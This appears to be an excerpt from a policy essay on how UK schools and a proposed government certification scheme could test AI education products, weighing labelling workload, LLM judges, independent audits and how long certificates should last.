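Testing takes time, and schools have little to spare. MPs heard in September that school leaders are struggling to respond to the growth of AI, Tes reports in *Schools ‘desperate’ for clearer AI guidance* (2026). Powell argues in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* that schools need "more help and support, not just more expectations".

For suppliers, the difficulty is instead that their products change quickly. In a speech republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that carries parliamentary debates, a member argued that schools can't easily tell good AI products from poor ones, and that products change too fast for randomised trials to settle the matter. If a trial takes a year, the model it tested may well be out of use by the time it ends.

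This is a strong argument against requiring a trial for every update, but a much weaker one against testing outputs. Software can send 3,000 prompts in an afternoon. If a person needs 30 seconds to label each reply, labelling a sample of 300 takes two and a half hours, or 30 hours a year for a monthly test. Even a small company can probably manage that. Tests for rare failures need much larger samples, and labelling 30,000 replies by hand would take 250 hours, so these tests need an LLM judge. Checking for wrong advice also takes longer per reply, because the labeller has to work through the problem.

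One supplier, Teachmate (2025), called the first version of the standards proportionate and said it would not stifle useful tools. But Teachmate had helped review the document, and its tool is for teachers, so many of the rules don't apply to it. A company with an AI tutor for children has to do far more to comply, especially since the 2026 update.

The case for independent checks is that paperwork can't show how a product behaves. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education technology platforms, calls for independent audits of what the systems do. In written evidence to Parliament, it warns that without them schools will keep adopting tools whose safety is "assumed, but not demonstrated". The proposed certification scheme could provide these audits if the department tests the products and doesn't just collect suppliers' declarations.

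Central testing would also save schools a lot of repeated work. If 1,000 schools each spent three hours testing the same tutor, they would spend 3,000 hours in total, and each would still have too few runs to detect a rare failure. One laboratory could run a far larger test in a fraction of that time and share the results with all of them.

Schools would still need to run their own checks, because their settings and instructions affect what pupils see. A teacher could use a pupil account to try 10 or 20 prompts from the next day's lesson. That is far too few to estimate a failure rate, but it would reveal a filter that someone had switched off or a tutor that always gave the answer. The department would also have to decide how long a certificate lasts. If it stayed valid after the supplier replaced the model, schools would be relying on a test of the old one.
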